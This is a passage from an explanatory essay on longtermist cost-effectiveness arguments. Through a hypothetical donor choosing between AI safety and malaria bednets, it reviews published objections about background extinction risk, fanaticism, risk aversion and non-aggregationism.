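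This makes the calculation possible but not reliable. Shivani still has to decide how AI safety and bednets compare if something she hasn't thought of turns out to matter most. She can treat the two as equal in that case and choose by her original estimates, but if she has no basis for doing so, she again has a range of probabilities. Since the question is what is rational given the available evidence, the medieval donors may also have chosen well, although their project looks badly mistaken today.

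In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that published estimates of the value of preventing extinction have overlooked three important factors, and infers that there are probably more.

### Risks in later centuries

One of the neglected factors is the risk from other catastrophes. If humanity avoids extinction this century, something else may cause it in the next. Masrani had argued that people should favour the present because tomorrow may not arrive. That possibility is a reason to expect fewer future people, but not a reason to care less about well-being because it comes later.

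The 2019 paper allows for this by giving humanity only a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. But if the risk of extinction were the same in every century, even a 1% chance would require a risk of only about 1 in 2 million per century. The paper also supposes that $1 billion would lower the risk from AI by 1 in 100,000, which is about 20 times the total risk per century. The two assumptions are consistent only if later centuries are much safer than this one.

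As an illustration, suppose that 10 billion people live in each century and that the risk of extinction is 10% in every century after this one. Humanity can then expect about 9 further centuries:

0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.9<sup>3</sup> + … = 9

That makes 90 billion future people. Shivani's gift lowers the risk this century by 1 in 10 billion, so it is expected to save about 9 lives instead of 100,000. If the risk in each later century is 50%, humanity can expect one further century, and her gift is expected to save about 1 life. The expected number of lives saved falls below the 2019 bednet figure once the later risk exceeds about 26% a century.

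Thorstad makes the same kind of correction to several published estimates. The 2021 paper's lowest estimate is 10<sup>14</sup> future people. He recalculates it as 10<sup>12</sup> at a constant risk of 1% a century, and 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> at 20%. Spending $10,000 on AI safety would then save 100 lives in the first case and 4 in the second, still more than the 2.5 it would save if spent on bednets.

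Thorstad's main example is the 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the source of Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures, including the $250 billion programme. The study uses three methods to estimate the risk of a biological catastrophe. Under the two that give the lower risks, saving a year of life costs between $18 and $1,600. He adds the risk from other catastrophes and assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century. The cost then rises to between $1,800 and $150,000 if the total risk is 1% a century, and to between $35,000 and $3.1 million if it is 20%.

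Thorstad estimates that the best global health projects cost about $100 per year of life. In his revised model, pandemic prevention is cheaper than that only if the total risk is 1% and the estimate of biological risk comes from the third method, which gives the highest figure. Greaves and MacAskill had set that method aside as flawed.

Thorstad also corrects the assumption, common in published estimates, that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and he cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if current trends continue, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no catastrophe. Shivani's gift to AI safety would then save 2 or 3 lives, about as many as a gift to bednets would. Many of those future people would be born within the next hundred years, so much of the benefit would come in the near future.

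The illustration with a 10% later risk leaves AI risk low in this century. Someone who expects later centuries to be dangerous may think this one is too. If AI poses a 10% risk this century, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of catastrophes, Shivani's gift lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million and is worth 900 lives. The result then depends mostly on the share of catastrophes that $1 billion prevents, the figure for which Greaves and MacAskill have the least evidence.

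Shivani could also restore the much larger figures by supposing that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk of extinction will fall to a very low level and stay there. If she gives a billion safe years a 1% chance, her estimate returns to the 10<sup>15</sup> people of the 2019 paper. A chance of about 3 in 10 million of that future would be enough for AI safety to match bednets.

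Thorstad objects to this way of arguing in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He thinks longtermists often answer doubts about a disputed claim by saying that it deserves at least some nontrivial probability, and that their argument needs no more than that. He considers these claims implausible to begin with and thinks the existing arguments do little to support them, so he asks for better arguments before Shivani or anyone else relies on them.

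## Objections that remain if her estimates are accepted

Suppose that Shivani accepts all of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. If she gives her $10,000 to AI safety, it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe, so she will almost certainly save nobody. The same money spent on bednets would save 2.5 people in expectation, with about a 92% chance of saving at least one if the deaths are independent of one another.

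### A 1 in 10 billion chance

Ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism, because a big enough prize can outweigh any near-certain good, however small the chance of winning it. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving 1,000 people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it lets 1,000 people die and almost certainly saves no one. Intuitively, it seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

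Greaves and MacAskill find the worry about fanaticism weaker for a society than for a single donor. A cyclist has about a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile ride, and wearing a helmet because of that risk isn't fanatical. A society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has ten times that chance of making a difference. For a donor like Shivani, the closest everyday comparison they offer is fastening a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. Her chance of making a difference is a tenth of that, and they admit that people may have other reasons for wearing seatbelts on short trips.

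The 2021 paper wrongly derives the donor's 1 in 10 billion from a programme that costs $10 billion and lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. Her share of that reduction would be 1 in 100 billion. The 1 in 10 billion figure is correct for the $1 billion programme that Greaves and MacAskill use elsewhere in the paper.

The worry about tiny probabilities is hard to accept for Shivani and reject for society. A hundred thousand donors like her have $1 billion between them. If each buys bednets because a 1 in 10 billion chance is too small to count, together they give up a 1 in 100,000 chance. A government with the same money would be right to take that chance, and so would the manager of a common fund that the donors paid into, although the fund would buy the same work as their separate donations.

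Shivani could reply that she controls only her own gift, but the same is true of every other donor. A rule for ignoring small chances then leads to different decisions depending on who holds the money. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill objected to a view on which society ought to focus on the far future but none of its members ought to. By 2021, they allowed that the chance might be too small for an individual to act on but not too small for a society. However, they are inclined to trust their intuitions about society and distrust intuitions about very small probabilities.

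### The cost of rejecting fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill also suspect that any theory that avoids fanaticism will have worse problems. They cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about a sequence of gambles, such as saving 3 people for certain, then a 99% chance of saving 30, then a 98% chance of saving 300, and so on. Each step multiplies the number of people who could be saved by 10 and the chance of saving them by 0.99. After about 2,300 steps, the chance is below 1 in 10 billion.

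If each gamble is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving 3 people for certain. To avoid that conclusion, Shivani has to say that at some step no prize, however large, would make up for a very slightly lower chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call such views timid. They show that timid views imply extreme risk aversion in some cases and can make the ranking of two options depend on events that neither option could affect, such as those in an unreachable galaxy.

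Shivani can prefer bednets without being timid, however. Suppose she values saving *n* people at the square root of *n*, so that saving 100 people is ten times as good as saving one. A large enough prize can then always make up for a lower chance. But with the 10<sup>15</sup> future people of the 2019 paper, AI safety scores only about 0.003, against 1.7 for bednets:

√10<sup>15</sup> × 1/10<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.003

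With 10<sup>24</sup> future people, AI safety scores 100, well ahead of the alternatives. Beckstead and Thomas's argument gives Shivani a reason to accept that some prize would be large enough, but she can still deny that the future is that large.

The philosopher Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a more direct reason for setting tiny chances aside. She argues that expected value has no moral importance in itself, and is useful only when it matches what someone can reasonably expect to happen. It does with bednets, since Shivani can expect to save roughly the calculated number of people. The calculation for AI safety gives 100,000 lives, but there is no realistic outcome in which her gift saves that number, because it will either change nothing or save the whole future. Curran's view explains why expected value is a good guide in ordinary cases, but she still needs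 to say how likely a benefit must be before someone can reasonably expect it.

### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

A risk-averse person gives extra weight to avoiding bad results. Shivani might be risk-averse about how the world goes or about how much difference she makes.

If Shivani is risk-averse about how the world goes, Greaves and MacAskill think their case becomes stronger, because extinction would be far worse than a few more deaths from malaria. *Choosing a future for humanity*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, disputes this. Helping humanity survive makes both a long happy future and a long miserable one more likely. Suppose it adds nine times as much to the chance of the happy future as to the chance of an equally large miserable one. Expected value favours survival, but someone who gives the miserable future ten times the weight would prefer extinction. The essay concludes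 that a risk-averse philanthropist should support a "Quiet End Fund" over a "Happy Future Foundation". This argument counts against preventing extinction but gives Shivani no clear reason to buy bednets.

Risk aversion about Shivani's own contribution, such as the square-root rule, does favour bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 figures, the square root of *n*, or any power below about 0.69, is enough to reverse their ranking, although they said that year that only quite extreme aversion of this kind would do so.

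A similar distinction applies to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. Donating to AI safety is like betting on the second urn, because its chances of success are less well known than those of donating to bednets.

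Greaves and MacAskill use the urns to show why it matters whether the aversion concerns the overall outcome or the donor's own contribution. To adapt their example, suppose that 100 patients will live if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. A donor can arrange for 100 other patients to live either if that ball is black or if a ball drawn from the known urn is black. If she chooses the first option, exactly 100 people will live. If she chooses the second, the number could be 200, 100 or none. A donor who wants known odds for her own contribution will choose the known urn, and so give up the guarantee that 100 people will live.

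Greaves and MacAskill think it is more fitting for an altruist to care about the overall result. They see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness makes that result more ambiguous, since estimates of extinction risk already range from about 1% to 50%. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though they cite philosophers who defend it.

One objection is that people have to justify their choices to those they could have helped. If a child dies for lack of a bed net, telling her parents that the money went to something almost certain to make no difference is a poor answer. Curran's view supports this objection, because she thinks expected value matters only through the justifications people can offer each other. But Shivani wants to improve the world as much as possible, so the objection applies more naturally to someone with a different aim.

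### Deepti and the argument from high stakes

In her 2019 talk, Greaves imagined that Shivani has a "close-minded sister", Deepti, who doesn't set out to do the most good. Greaves argued that Deepti ought to choose as Shivani does, because the best far-future options are likely to be enormously better than the best near-future ones, and any plausible moral theory gives more weight to consequences when a great deal is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill call this the stakes-sensitivity argument.

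Most people think morality lets them favour their own families and projects, and forbids some acts even when those acts would do good. But these permissions and prohibitions seem to weaken as the stakes rise. Many people reject Kant's theory because he held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. In Britain during the Second World War, people plausibly had a duty to live frugally, leave their families and risk their lives.

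The 2021 version of the argument applies only when the choice breaks no serious moral prohibition and any permission it overrides is comparatively minor. It could still be true that Deepti may always save her own child and must never torture anyone. The argument is clearest for money she has already set aside for charity, since she only has to send it somewhere else. Greaves and MacAskill don't try to settle how much more she should give, but they think most people in rich countries are nowhere near the limit of what morality could demand.

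The argument depends on how one measures the stakes. On the 2019 figures, Deepti's $10,000 has an expected value of 100,000 lives. But someone who thinks that a 1 in 10 billion chance is too small for Shivani to act on can also deny that Deepti has much at stake. So extending the argument to people with other aims doesn't avoid the worry about fanaticism.

### Many small benefits against one life

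Shivani could also accept the expected values but deny that they give her a duty. Most people would save one person from death rather than give any number of others a lick of a lollipop. Non-aggregationists infer that trivial benefits don't count when somebody's life is at stake, however many people would receive them. This view can lead them to favour option A over B, B over C and C over A, so they usually apply it to what people ought to do rather than to which outcomes are better. Non-aggregationism is therefore an objection to deontic strong longtermism but not to the axiological form.

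Curran applies this idea to a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund work on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his money would halve that risk. The AI work saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment. But it lowers each citizen's risk of death by only 1 in 2 million, while each patient goes from certain death to almost certain survival. Curran thinks the citizens' claims are too weak to compete with the patients'. She compares their claims to that of a man who won't cross a road to help a choking child because of a tiny risk that a car will hit him. He would be wrong to refuse, so a tiny risk to one person can't compete with another person's life.

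Some philosophers reply that the citizens' individual chances don't matter, because somebody will die without the AI work even if nobody knows who. Curran answers that this would be true if the risks were independent, since about 50 more people would then die, but a catastrophe kills everyone or no one. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that 50 people will die if he treats them, because he is almost certain that nobody will.

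Deepti's choice is less stark than Arthur's, because bednets also spread small benefits over many people. On GiveWell's figures for Guinea, nets lower each protected person's risk of death by only about 1 in 1,400. Greaves and MacAskill noted in 2019 that a non-aggregationist might therefore prefer giving cash to people chosen in advance. Even so, a gift to AI safety gives each future person a 1 in 10 billion chance of benefiting, about 7 million times smaller than the reduction in risk from nets. The online essay *If Contractualism, Then AMF* uses this difference to argue for malaria nets. Contractualism judges an act by whether people could reasonably object to the principles that permit it, and it compares their objections one at a time rather than adding them up.

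Greaves and MacAskill reply that non-aggregationism would excuse people from too many duties. Their examples are fighting in the Second World War, voting and cutting carbon emissions, which people sometimes have a duty to do even though each person's contribution gives anyone else only a tiny expected benefit. In a 2021 footnote, they concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that choosing between the near and far future may involve this. The concession matters most for cases like Arthur's. A donor who buys bednets doesn't know whose lives they will save either, although she can expect to save someone.

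In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a harder case for her view. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either remove the risk or pay to treat one dying patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 people in expectation, but each citizen's claim is weak, so her view seems to favour treating Donald. Yet she accepts that governments should protect people from such disasters.

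Curran answers this by judging a whole programme of protection instead of each project. If a government protected 2,000 such cities from independent risks, it would have a 63% chance of saving at least one. She admits that even a 70% chance of saving someone is awkward for strict contractualists, because it is still a weaker claim than Donald's. She suggests that a theory could deal with this by letting claims of similar strength add up. Judging programmes as a whole would also justify adding an inexpensive but useless project to a successful programme.

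On Curran's view, grouping Shivani or Deepti with 99,999 other donors doesn't justify funding AI safety, because their joint chance of averting a catastrophe is still only 1 in 100,000. On the 2021 figures, an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening, so even eliminating the risk would probably save nobody. Curran's view therefore treats donors and society alike, but only by rejecting AI safety spending for both. Someone who thought a catastrophe was likely and preventable could reach a different conclusion.

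If claims of similar strength can add up, society's position may still be better than a donor's. If society spends $1 billion, each future person's chance of benefiting is only about 70 times smaller than that of someone who gets a net, compared with 7 million times smaller for the donor's gift. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

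### Sophie, Adam and other decisions

Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2019 that their conclusion probably also holds for people who can't choose freely between causes. Their example is Sophie, who is choosing between two programmes that treat children for parasitic worms. One reaches more children per dollar, but the other is in a country whose economy is growing faster, so the benefits to later incomes grow more quickly. Looking further ahead could reverse her ranking of the two programmes.

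But this could happen well within the near future. If the first programme reaches 20% more children and incomes grow two percentage points faster in the second country, the second programme's yearly benefit overtakes the first's after about nine years. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the example concerns decades rather than millennia, but they expect similar points to hold over longer periods. By 2021 they were more cautious, calling it "possible, but far from obvious" that the far future matters most in a much wider range of decisions, such as whether to have a child or how to spend a budget within one field.

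The case of Adam, a young graduate, is closer to Shivani's. He can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher, and Greaves and MacAskill think that the reasons for Shivani to fund AI safety also apply to his choice. A career may contribute much more than a single gift. If Adam's career contributed as much as $5 million in donations, his chance of averting a catastrophe would be 1 in 20 million, which is still small but 500 times Shivani's.

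In *The Scope of Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper, Thorstad largely grants the case for a cause-neutral donor but doubts that it extends to many other decisions. He argues that options with overwhelmingly valuable far-future effects are rare, because for most acts the probability of a large effect falls quickly as the size of the effect grows, and possible benefits and harms tend to cancel out. Shivani can search every field for an exception, but Sophie has to choose between two deworming programmes, and possibly neither is one. Even people who can choose freely may never have thought of the exceptional options.

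The minimal longtermism that Greaves and Tarsney describe is similarly narrow. It applies to a few risks and a few kinds of decision, and it concerns only the value of spending a little more now to reduce those risks.

The faster returns to AI safety spending fall, the less that spending can grow before the next dollar would do as much good if spent on bednets. Suppose the value of the next dollar halves each time total spending doubles. On the lowest population estimate in the 2021 paper, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets. Spending could then rise from the $30 million a year that Greaves and MacAskill reported to about $120 billion a year before the two were equally good. That is far less than a tenth of the world's income. On their main estimate, the world could not afford to spend enough on AI safety to make them equal.
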